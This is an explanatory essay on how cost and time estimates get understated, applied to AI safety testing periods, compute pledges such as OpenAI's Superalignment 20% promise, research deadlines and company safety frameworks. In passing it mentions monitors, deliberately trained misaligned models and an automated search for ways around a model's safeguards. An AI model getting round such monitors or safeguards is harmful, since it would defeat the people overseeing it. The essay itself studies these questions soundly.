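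*Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes one of these interviews. A planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimate and raised the passenger forecast of a project for a local politician who wanted to win a federal grant. The finished line cost more and carried fewer people than forecast. When reporters asked why, the politician, who had wanted the low figure, blamed the staff for making a mistake.

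Planners can make a forecast misleading just by changing its assumptions. An article in TR News, a transport research magazine, explains that a computer model will predict more passengers if planners assume that jobs in the city centre will grow quickly or that car ownership will grow slowly. Planners can lower a cost estimate just as easily by assuming that nothing will go wrong. The company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors in 1987 that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. The World Bank calls this kind of estimate the "EGAP principle", short for "everything goes according to plan".

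A tester could do the same with the 30-day evaluation described earlier. Assuming that the first of the five four-day rounds will work cuts the estimate to 14 days. The tester would have estimated the length of each step honestly, but the total would still mislead anyone who took it for the expected time.

Some people in the industry admit why they understate costs. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Such admissions show that some forecasters misstate costs on purpose, but not how many do. Wachs thought the abuse was "nearly universal", but acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial.

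### From one-sided errors to lying

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl wanted to know whether Wachs's cases were typical. They collected 258 transport projects from 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998 and worth about $90 billion. They compared each project's final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate decision makers had when they approved it.

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun |
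|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% |
| All | 258 | 28% |

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects. Among the 111 projects with a known year of approval, later estimates were no more accurate than earlier ones, and a test on 246 projects by year of completion gave the same result.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues infer lying from these figures by ruling out other explanations. If planners found the future hard to predict, they would overestimate about as often as they underestimate. If they lacked experience or good methods, 70 years of practice should have improved their estimates. The authors also reject optimism, since a whole profession would have had to fool itself for decades. But promoters make money when a project goes ahead and rarely suffer for having been too optimistic. The authors conclude that lying explains the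 pattern best, though they write that they have not given final proof, which would require asking a large number of forecasters about their intentions.

The gap between rail and roads suggests that competition matters. American states receive most of their highway money by formula, while cities compete for rail grants from a limited federal budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that this competition gives rail promoters more reason to understate costs, but they call the idea speculation. Rail projects may also be harder to build.

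Interviews about one of these grant programmes, New Starts, support the idea. The American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA* summarises research by Voulgaris, who found that between 1990 and 2003 the programme had too little money for all the projects seeking it. Forecasters therefore had a reason to overestimate passenger numbers, to gain an advantage over other applicants. Forecasters later became more accountable and were encouraged to make their models' inputs public, and their forecasts gradually became more accurate. So forecasts can improve, despite the lack of improvement in the 2002 data, although we can't tell from this change whether forecasters became more honest or just better at forecasting.

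### What the critics got right

In 2018, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the 2002 study, calling its findings "fake news" and its authors as crafty as Machiavelli. They argued that the sample did not represent transport projects in general and should have included 383 projects. They wanted to measure overruns from the budget at the signing of the contract, which comes later and usually gives a smaller overrun. They argued that overruns come from complexity and changes in a project's scope, that nobody had shown deception caused them, and that error and lying were not the only possible explanations.

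Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the contract is the right starting point for judging a contractor, but that judging whether decision makers were well informed requires starting from the figure they had when they decided. The 2002 study had already acknowledged that its sample was unrepresentative, and had argued that this probably made overruns look smaller, because managers of the worst projects have reason to keep their data private. A later dataset of 2,062 projects gave similar results. Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian projects had found overruns in 95% of them, even when measured from the contract. Planners also know that projects grow in scope, but keep leaving that growth out of their estimates.

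This convincingly supports the claim that most large transport projects cost more than their promoters forecast, but its support for the claim about lying is much weaker. The statistical test rejects the hypothesis that random errors were equally likely to make forecasts too high or too low, but honest errors can also be one-sided.

Costs can double more easily than they can halve, so the most likely cost of a project is usually lower than its average cost. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve, with about the spread found in the 2002 study, honest planners who always gave the most likely cost would go over budget on about 63% of projects. Across all projects, costs would average 17% more than estimated. This would explain part of the pattern but not an overrun rate of 86%.

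Selection can also cause overruns, even when every estimate is honest. Suppose many proposed projects would each cost $100 million, and the estimates for them are spread evenly between $70 million and $130 million. If a funder approves only the projects with estimates below $90 million, every approved project will go over budget, by 26% on average. A manager who asks several testers how long an evaluation will take and plans around the shortest answer makes the same mistake.

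Optimism may also last longer than the 2002 study assumed. In a 2003 debate with Flyvbjerg, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo disputed that experts reliably learn from their own and other people's mistakes. Flyvbjerg writes that his later discussions with Kahneman showed the need to give psychological bias more weight. By 2018, he and his co-authors were describing delusion and deception as complementary explanations. This is more plausible than the 2002 abstract's claim that error could not explain the underestimates. Kahneman also changed his position, writing in 2011 that people who draw up unrealistic plans often want to get them approved.

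One-sided errors show that estimates are biased, but showing that a forecaster lied also requires evidence of what the forecaster believed. If an AI company's early plan lists 30 days for a set of tests and its final plan lists 12 days for the same tests, with no new staff or tools, that change would be better evidence of misrepresentation than a long series of overruns.

### Who gains from a low figure at an AI company

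Understating the time helps only if someone else has a say in the decision and would object to the true figure. An executive who has the power to cut testing to 12 days can do so without claiming that 12 days is enough, but has a reason to claim it to a board that can stop the launch.

| Who reports to whom | What a low figure could bring | What a high figure could bring | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
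| Safety team to executives | Approval from a manager who wants to launch | More staff and computers, and less blame if a test misses something | Colleagues with logs of earlier tests |
| Executives to the board | Permission to keep the launch date | An excuse for a launch that is late for other reasons | Board members who question testers directly |
| Company to the public and regulators | Short testing looks thorough enough | A proposed safety rule looks too expensive | External evaluators and regulators who can see the original plan |
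| External evaluator to the company | An invitation to test the next model | More time and better access | Other evaluators |

The interviews with planners suggest how a low estimate could reach a company's board. An executive might tell the head of testing that 30 days is too long and ask for another look. The head of testing comes back with 12 days, and the executive gives this to the board as the experts' estimate. The executive may not notice that they caused the reduction. Flyvbjerg cites psychological research in which people with power were more prone to several biases and more optimistic about risks, so the executive may sincerely believe the lower number.

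The safety committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release, so the company's leadership can't assume it will approve every date. If executives wanted to understate the time safety work needs, they would have most to gain by doing so to this committee. That incentive isn't evidence that they have done it. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 complained that they had too little time, not that anyone had falsified an estimate.

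Safety testing differs from construction in two ways, one that makes understating more attractive and one that makes it less so. First, anyone who understates testing time is less likely to be caught. A tunnel has to reach the other side, so its true cost eventually comes out, but testers given 12 days can stop on day 12 and leave a record in which the estimate looks correct. Second, an AI company often has less at stake in the estimate than the promoter of a railway line. A transport project may never start if its promoters give the true cost. By the time an AI company plans its final tests, it has already paid to train the model, and an honest estimate of 30 days would usually delay the launch rather than cancel it.

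### Reasons to say a higher number

People who ask for money usually exaggerate what they need. The Government Finance Officers Association, whose members manage public budgets in North America, describes inflated requests as the most common game in budgeting (*Budget Games*, 2025). A safety team that asks for staff, computers and time has the same incentive to exaggerate. It may also prefer a long evaluation because its members will take much of the blame if they miss something.

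Managers who expect padding tend to cut every request. If a manager always cuts a quarter, a tester who needs 30 days and asks for 30 will get 22 or 23. Next time the tester will ask for 40 and get 30. That is enough time, but the written estimate is now false, and a tester who keeps estimating honestly will always get too little. An outsider who later finds that the company cut a 40-day request to 30 might wrongly conclude that it cut the testing short.

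Comparing teams with each other doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *When Budget Controls Backfire* (Maussen, Verniest and Waeye, 2025) examines companies that rank managers by how well they meet cost targets. These rankings can discourage managers from colluding to misreport costs when competition for resources is low, but can encourage it when competition is high. Testing teams at AI companies usually have to compete for computing power and staff.

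A company may also exaggerate the cost of safety work when it opposes a new rule. Suppose a government proposes mandatory tests before every major release. A company could argue that the tests would take 60 days and put it far behind its foreign rivals, then tell the public at its next launch that it had completed equivalent tests in 12 days. Both figures could be accurate if the rule also required paperwork or outside review. If the tests and staff were the same, at least one figure would be wrong. A regulator could check whether they were the same by asking for both plans.

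Managers sometimes understate costs because they think a low estimate will limit spending. Wachs met forecasters who said they kept estimates low to save public money, since they believed contractors spend whatever the budget allows. A manager might likewise expect an evaluation to take 30 days but tell testers it takes 14, to stop them from taking 40. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl object that a false figure makes a bad project look better than a good one, and so wastes money. The manager could instead be honest and call the 14 days a target.

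### A toy model of testing time

A company doesn't need to misjudge the work, or lie about it, to test for less time when competition grows. Suppose it has to decide how many days, *t*, to test a model before launching it. Without any testing, the launch would cause a disaster with probability *p*, at a cost of *L*. Testing and repairs reduce the risk at a constant rate *k*, and each day of delay costs the company *d* in lost sales. The company wants to minimise the expected loss plus the cost of delay:

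*p*·exp(−*kt*)·*L* + *d*·*t*

It should continue testing as long as another day reduces the expected loss by more than *d*. The two are equal when *kp*·exp(−*kt*)·*L* = *d*, and solving for *t* gives the best testing time:

*t\** = (1/*k*)·ln(*kpL*/*d*)

The table uses invented numbers. The risk of a disaster without testing is 20%, a disaster costs $10 billion, and *k* is 0.05 a day, so each day of testing removes about 5% of the remaining risk. The table also shows the results if the company pays only a fifth of that cost and other people bear the rest.

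| Cost of a day's delay | Share of the loss the company bears | Best time for the company | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | All | 46 days | 2% |
| $50 million | All | 14 days | 10% |
| $10 million | One fifth | 14 days | 10% |
| $50 million | One fifth | 0 days | 20% |

If a rival's launch raises the cost of delay from $10 million to $50 million a day, the company's best testing time falls by 32 days, even though the model is just as dangerous and the tests work just as fast. If other people bear four fifths of the damage, the effect is the same as that fivefold rise in the cost of delay. When both happen, the company has no reason to test at all.

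A company that tested for 14 days because delay was expensive can truthfully say so, but it misrepresents the work if it presents 14 days as the time the testing needs. In this model, the time needed depends on how much risk is acceptable. Reducing the risk to 2% takes 46 days whatever a delay costs, and reducing it to 10% takes 14. A company could therefore mislead people without stating a false number, by saying that 14 days are enough and omitting that this leaves a 10% risk.

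In the model, lying is profitable when it saves more than the expected penalty. Suppose the board would insist on 46 days of testing if it knew that 14 days left a 10% risk. If delay costs $50 million a day and the company bears the whole loss, 46 days would cost it about $2.5 billion in delay and expected damage, compared with $1.7 billion for 14 days. Deceiving the board would save about $0.8 billion. With a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $8 billion to make the lie unprofitable. With a 50% chance, it would only have to exceed $1.6 billion, so better checking can replace very large fines.

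The company's best choice may also be bad for everyone else, even if the company pays for all the damage it causes. Suppose $40 million of the $50 million it loses each day goes as profit to a rival with an equally good and safe product. Society as a whole then loses only $10 million a day, and 46 days would be the better choice.

Real companies don't know *k*. Testers may find nothing for weeks and then find something serious, as happened with GPT-4. If someone assumes that *k* is 0.1 instead of 0.05, reducing the risk to 2% seems to take 23 days instead of 46. Nobody could easily show that the assumption was dishonest, so someone who wanted a shorter test would be more likely to adjust *k* than to invent a number of days.

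### When a rival can overtake

The toy model treats the cost of delay as fixed, but it depends partly on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes rivals' choices in a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

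A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to that team, and losing would be worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is attractive whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses the highest safety level that avoids this, which is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.125, which means an 87.5% chance of disaster. With the same enmity, a lead of 0.4 raises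 the safety level to 0.5.

More teams also make the race more dangerous in this model. If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is enmity. With enmity of 0.8, two teams would each choose 0.625, and five would each choose 0.25.

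Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. In their model with two teams and enmity held constant, average safety falls from 0.625 when nobody knows anyone's capability to about 0.41 when everyone does, because teams that know the race is close cut safety the most. This is a problem for anyone who wants companies to publish more, since publishing how capable an unreleased model is could make a close race more dangerous. Publishing how much time the model's tests need reveals much less about who is ahead.

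The model exaggerates the pressure on an ordinary launch because it assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything. AI companies release new systems every few months, and a company that loses one launch can win the next. The model also leaves out lying, because its teams choose their own safety levels and have no one to persuade.

Competition doesn't always reduce safety in this model. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader chooses full safety, because its rival would rather lose a safe race than win a dangerous one. This is consistent with the delays described earlier, several of which came from a company that probably had a lead.

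If customers can easily switch to a safer rival, a disaster costs the company more, which favors longer testing. In the toy model, fierce competition raised the cost of delay from $10 million to $50 million a day and cut the best testing time from 46 days to 14. If the company's loss from a disaster also rises, from $10 billion to $50 billion, the best testing time returns to 46 days.

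## How are safety budgets and research deadlines set?

The staff and computers available for testing a model depend on budgets that executives set months earlier, as does longer-term research, such as work on how to control a model more capable than the people supervising it. A company can base its safety budget on a list of the work it has to do, or it can set aside a share of its resources. OpenAI took the second approach in 2023 when it pledged 20% of its computing power, probably the best-known promise of this kind.

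### Lists and shares

Suppose a safety team plans 20 experiments and has to run each one three times. Each run takes 10,000 hours on one chip, so the team needs 600,000 chip-hours. That is 0.6% of the company's computing if it has 100 million chip-hours that year. If it has 300 million the next year, the same experiments would take 0.2%.

A fixed budget of 1% would give this team more than it needs in the first year and five times what it needs in the second. At a smaller company with 20 million chip-hours, 1% would cover only a third of the experiments. No one can therefore judge whether a percentage is big enough without also working out what the safety work requires.

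There are still good reasons to budget by share. Researchers can't list in advance every experiment for a problem nobody knows how to solve, and with a guaranteed share they don't have to argue for each allocation of chips. Some safety work also needs more computing as the company's total grows. If the 20 experiments have to run on the newest model, and that model takes three times as much computing to run as the last one, they need 1.8 million chip-hours out of 300 million, which is 0.6% again.

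Monitoring is a cost of this kind. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by only the work it covers, and that OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for it. If the monitoring covered everything OpenAI does, it would use a sixth of the company's computing. If it covered a tenth, it would use about 2%. The 20% figure may be need-driven, because OpenAI could have decided what to monitor and then measured how much computing that took. But it could also have set a budget first and designed the monitoring to fit.

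*The Checklist*, an essay about what Anthropic would have to do to succeed at safety, lists tasks such as largely solving alignment training for early transformative AI. Estimating the staff and computing needed for each task would turn the list into a budget. But the essay also treats staying close to the frontier as perhaps the company's top priority before such AI arrives, subject to safety constraints, because Anthropic's safety researchers need access to the best models.

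If that is right, some of the money Anthropic spends on making models more capable also supports safety. This makes safety's share of spending hard to define, since a company could count almost any training run as safety spending. A stricter definition would include only work that the company would drop if it cared only about sales. Even then, people would disagree about work that makes a model both safer and more useful.

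### A fifth of what?

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI gave it four years to solve the core technical problem. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company pledged this work "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date", spread over the four years.

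OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run many copies of it to do the rest of the alignment research. To build it, OpenAI intended to develop a training method that would work on tasks people struggle to judge, check the resulting model for bad behaviour, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models. OpenAI did not publish a cost for any of these steps or explain how they added up to 20%.

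OpenAI's four-year deadline seems to be a target based on when the world might need a solution, rather than an estimate of how long the research would take. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade, so a solution by July 2027 would come in time. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success.

The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to a percentage of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which probably included chips it had ordered but not yet received. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" in its description of the pledge, and its headline referred to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Many readers must have expected the pledge to cover a fifth of all the computing power the company would have in later years.

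Even the team did not know how to calculate its share, according to a person quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). It could have been 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The table compares these readings with 20% of current capacity, for an imaginary company that starts with 100 units of computing and doubles its capacity each year.

| Reading of the pledge | Total for safety over four years | Share of all computing in those years |
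|---|---|---|
| 5% of the original 100 units each year | 20 units | 1.3% |
| 20% of the original 100 units each year | 80 units | 5.3% |
| 20% of current capacity each year | 300 units | 20% |

The most generous reading gives the team 15 times as much computing as the least generous, though anyone could call either one 20%. OpenAI's computing has probably grown even faster than this. Greg Brockman, its president, testified in May 2026 that its computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). A fifth of that would have risen from about $6 million to $10 billion.

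A pledge based on a fixed amount of computing gets easier to keep as the company grows. If the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was worth $2 billion, a figure invented for illustration, the whole pledge would cost $400 million, or about three days of the company's 2026 computing costs.

Kahn's source mentioned a third possibility, in which the team would get 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the computing in the fourth year. On that reading, nobody could say before 2027 that OpenAI had broken the pledge. But that schedule would be a strange way to meet a four-year deadline, because researchers need early experiments to decide which later ones to run.

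### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams.

Six people familiar with the team's work spoke to Kahn anonymously. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its share came through the ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for more chips between revisions, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

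The team did publish research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, the shortage of computing power limited its work on more ambitious ideas.

Leike made a similar complaint publicly after resigning. He wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement makes the anonymous accounts more credible, although he did not say how much computing power the team received.

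OpenAI had publicly promised this team's work a large share of its chips, and according to the sources it refused requests while the team was far below that share. Without the promise and the shortfall, the refusals would prove little, because chips were scarce, other teams surely wanted more of them too, and people competing for a budget have reason to ask for more than they need.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting computing began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman and the company's staff forced the board to take Altman back. Another said the team had lacked computing from the start. The sources also told Kahn that once Sutskever was gone, nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure computing for it. The team's budget may therefore have depended on his standing with the leadership rather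 than on what its work required.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike on X and wrote that the company's safety work had to keep improving as the stakes rose with each model. They wanted to emphasize testing models in development over theoretical approaches to future ones. That may have been a sensible change, but they did not address in their reply how much computing power the team had received.

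OpenAI's better defence was that its announcement dedicated the 20% to solving superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so computing that other teams used for this purpose could count. In the summer of 2024, Altman described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This version omits "secured to date", which could make the pledge much larger. It also replaces superintelligence alignment with safety of any kind, so OpenAI could meet much of the pledge by monitoring its current products.

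Competition may also have raised the pledge. OpenAI's announcement ended with an appeal for researchers to apply, and a fifth of the company's computing power was an attractive offer to people who could have worked for a rival. A company can promise a large safety budget to recruit researchers, then have a reason to use the chips for products because it is also competing for customers. It can make both decisions without estimating how much computing power the research needs.

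### What the Musk trial added

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk claimed that the company had betrayed its charitable mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), so the case was unlikely to produce a full account of OpenAI's safety budget.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher whose team OpenAI also disbanded in 2024, testified that the company was very focused on research when she joined in 2021 and became more focused on products, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. She also testified that Microsoft released GPT-4 through Bing in India before the board responsible for reviewing its safety had evaluated it. Her testimony supports Leike's general complaint but doesn't show how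 OpenAI divided its chips.

According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. If she is right, Altman misstated a safety requirement to another executive, which would be closer to strategic misrepresentation than anything in the complaints about short testing periods. But her testimony was about whether a model needed a review, and it doesn't show that anyone understated the cost of safety work.

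KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The jury was deciding whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, so its verdict neither confirms nor refutes the claims about the Superalignment team's computing resources.

### Counting people and chips in 2026

Newer figures describe OpenAI and Anthropic, but they measure different things.

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
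|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | About 25 people | Staff remaining on the Superalignment team | Other safety teams |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20% | Extra computing for work under the new monitoring | How much of OpenAI's work that is |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | Expected cost of all computing | The part spent on safety |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | About $800 billion | Commitments to buy computing | The part meant for safety |
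| Anthropic, November 2026 | More than 100 people, after dozens earlier | Staff moving to alignment, security and safeguards | Staff already doing this work |

None of these gives a company's total safety budget. There is also no agreed definition of safety staff, so these two companies can't be compared fairly with Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. One company might count everyone who works on privacy or content moderation, while another might count only alignment researchers.

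Anthropic's transfer of technical staff is the largest recent change. Constantin reports that the company had already moved dozens of them out of its core capability teams before it moved 100 or more in November, a group that included several of its most senior capabilities leads. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the move as a plan to reassign engineers, so some may not have started yet.

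The transfer would be 10% of a technical staff of 1,000 but only 2% of a staff of 5,000. It also combines security with alignment. Protecting a model's weights from theft is important for safety, but the weights are also among Anthropic's most valuable property, so even a company indifferent to safety would want to protect them.

The move probably slows Anthropic's work on capabilities, since senior people are hard to replace. That makes it a more convincing sign of priorities than an announcement of new hiring, which would leave the capability teams intact. But Anthropic had just delayed pretraining its next model, so some of these people may have had less urgent work.

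Anthropic's security work shows how a manager could estimate staffing from a list of tasks. Constantin also reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. At 40 hours a week, 100 engineers would need four and a half weeks to fix 18,000 issues if each took an hour, and 18 weeks if each took four hours. Some issues surely take minutes and others days, and AI can fix many of them, but a manager could replace these guesses with records of how long fixes took. Anthropic has not explained whether it reached the figure of 100 people this way.

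Money is unlikely to limit Anthropic's safety work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That would pay for the $1.9 million laboratory trial with beginners almost 70,000 times. Chips are a tighter constraint, since Mowshowitz expects the company to need more than its $800 billion of commitments will buy. Skilled people are also scarce.

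A small share of spending can pay for a lot of testing. OpenAI's automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards used 700,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $1.4 million, or about 0.003% of the company's expected computing costs for 2026. This percentage doesn't show that the search was too small. Judging that would require knowing how quickly the search was still finding new weaknesses when it stopped.

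### Dated research goals

Research deadlines are harder to set than testing deadlines because nobody has done the research before. Four research goals with public deadlines had quite different outcomes.

| Goal | Announced | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core problem of superintelligence alignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 |
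| Anthropic: interpretability that reliably detects most problems in models | April 2025 | 2027 | Tools in use, but not reliable enough to be the main defence |
| OpenAI: an automated AI research intern | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | Autumn 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |

The only goal that a company has met so far is a capability goal, OpenAI's goal of building a research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Comparing this goal with Superalignment's isn't a fair way to show that companies meet their capability goals and neglect their safety goals. OpenAI set the intern goal less than a year ahead, when it could already see how quickly its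 coding agents were improving, and it judged the result itself, whereas Superalignment had a deadline four years away and no working method to extend.

OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher and then use it to solve the main alignment problem by July 2027. OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says such a system could also do alignment research. If this is the system the Superalignment team had in mind, OpenAI's target for the first step is now eight months after the original deadline for the whole plan.

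In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its answers, to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team would stop emphasizing complete explanations of models, which had proved difficult, and focus on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better, and Anthropic already used monitors based on them.

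Anthropic may still be pursuing the 2027 goal despite this change. A tool might detect most of a model's problems without explaining the whole model, so dropping the attempt at a complete explanation could even help Anthropic reach the goal sooner. But 18 months from December 2026 is June 2028, so some of the new work may pay off only after the deadline.

### Why a goal might be missed

A research team can miss its deadline because the problem was harder than anyone could have known, because its members were too optimistic, or because the company assigned staff and chips to product work instead. More than one of these causes can apply, but only the last follows directly from competition.

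Suppose a team plans 100 experiments and expects each to take one unit of computing. The company promises 100 units but delivers 40. The team was also too optimistic (the planning fallacy), and each experiment takes 1.5 units, so it completes about 27. With all the promised computing it would have completed about 67, so optimism accounts for about 33 of the missing experiments and the computing shortfall for the other 40. If all 100 experiments would still have left the problem unsolved, the problem was also harder than the plan assumed.

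Outsiders can sometimes tell why a safety team has fallen behind schedule. If the company cut the team's resources beforehand, the cut may be to blame. An optimistic schedule is more likely to be the cause if the team has all the resources it planned for and its experiments keep overrunning, as similar ones did before. The difficulty of the problem is the best explanation when the experiments finish on time but the methods don't work, especially if well-funded groups elsewhere also fail.

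The evidence that the Superalignment team lacked computing power is fairly strong, since Leike and Kahn's sources agree on it. But even with the full 20% it was promised, the team might well have missed its deadline, because four years was a very short time to solve a problem for which OpenAI admitted it had no solution. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, so nobody can know how much the shortage contributed to its failure.

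Anthropic's change of direction looks more like a response to a hard problem. Its interpretability team had trouble with one approach and moved towards another that was working better. Amodei's original date may also have been optimistic. Nothing in Lindsey's announcement suggests that the team lost people or chips to products, and in the same period Anthropic was moving staff from capability work to safety. Competition may still have influenced the 18-month horizon, because a team has less reason to begin ten-year research if it expects much more powerful models soon.

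## What do safety frameworks promise about time, and have the promises held?

Companies can miss a research goal without breaking a rule, but they make firmer promises in their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do before they train or release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise certain assessments, but none promises testers a minimum number of days. Their earlier frameworks included specific time commitments, such as a new round of tests every three months, but the companies have since removed most of these.

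### What the current rules require

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | OpenAI, version 2, April 15, 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fixed testing period or frequency? | No testing period, but a risk report every 3–6 months | No | No |
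| What triggers an assessment? | The calendar, a much more capable public model, or a much riskier internal one | A new frontier model, or a major change in how people can use an old one | The first outside release of a new frontier model, or a large enough gain in a later version |
| Must a release wait? | An analysis has to accompany a much more capable model, but outside review can finish later | Yes, for safeguards on models with dangerous capabilities | Yes, for the assessment and for approval of any remaining risk |
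| Who can accept the risk? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's leadership, which the board's safety committee oversees | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Can a rival's conduct loosen the rules? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic separates its fullest assessments, the risk reports, from its launches. Since July 2026, a report has only had to cover the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. One of Anthropic's reasons was that staff would otherwise have had to add very recent changes at short notice. Outside review is required if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. The reviewer may receive the report up to a week after the board does and then has 30 days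 to comment, so the comments could arrive 37 days after the board receives the report, when the board could already have approved it. Anthropic hopes to complete such reviews before the board considers a report, but doesn't yet require this.

Google DeepMind's rules come closer to scheduling assessments by need. After each round of later-stage training, staff check whether the new version has gained meaningful abilities. They repeat the full assessment only if the gain could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. A small group of trusted testers can use a model before its full assessment if the governance function accepts the risk.

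It isn't clear who at Google would stop a launch if the safety assessment ran late. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The person who approves the remaining risk may also be responsible for the launch date.

METR's comparison of company frameworks includes two more from 2025, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Meta reserves its highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. If a rival releases a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model is no longer unique in that respect, and its risk rating can fall.

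xAI set numerical limits instead. For example, it would accept the risk of misuse if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with weapons. By the 3/*n* rule described earlier, 60 requests without a single answer would show this with 95% confidence, and a computer can run 60 requests in minutes. A limit like this is easy to check and costs almost no time, but it covers only the kinds of request on the list, and a determined attacker would try others.

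### When a rival goes first

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, under its April 2025 framework, would consider releasing even a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) summarises the conditions. OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's release has changed the level of risk, announce publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

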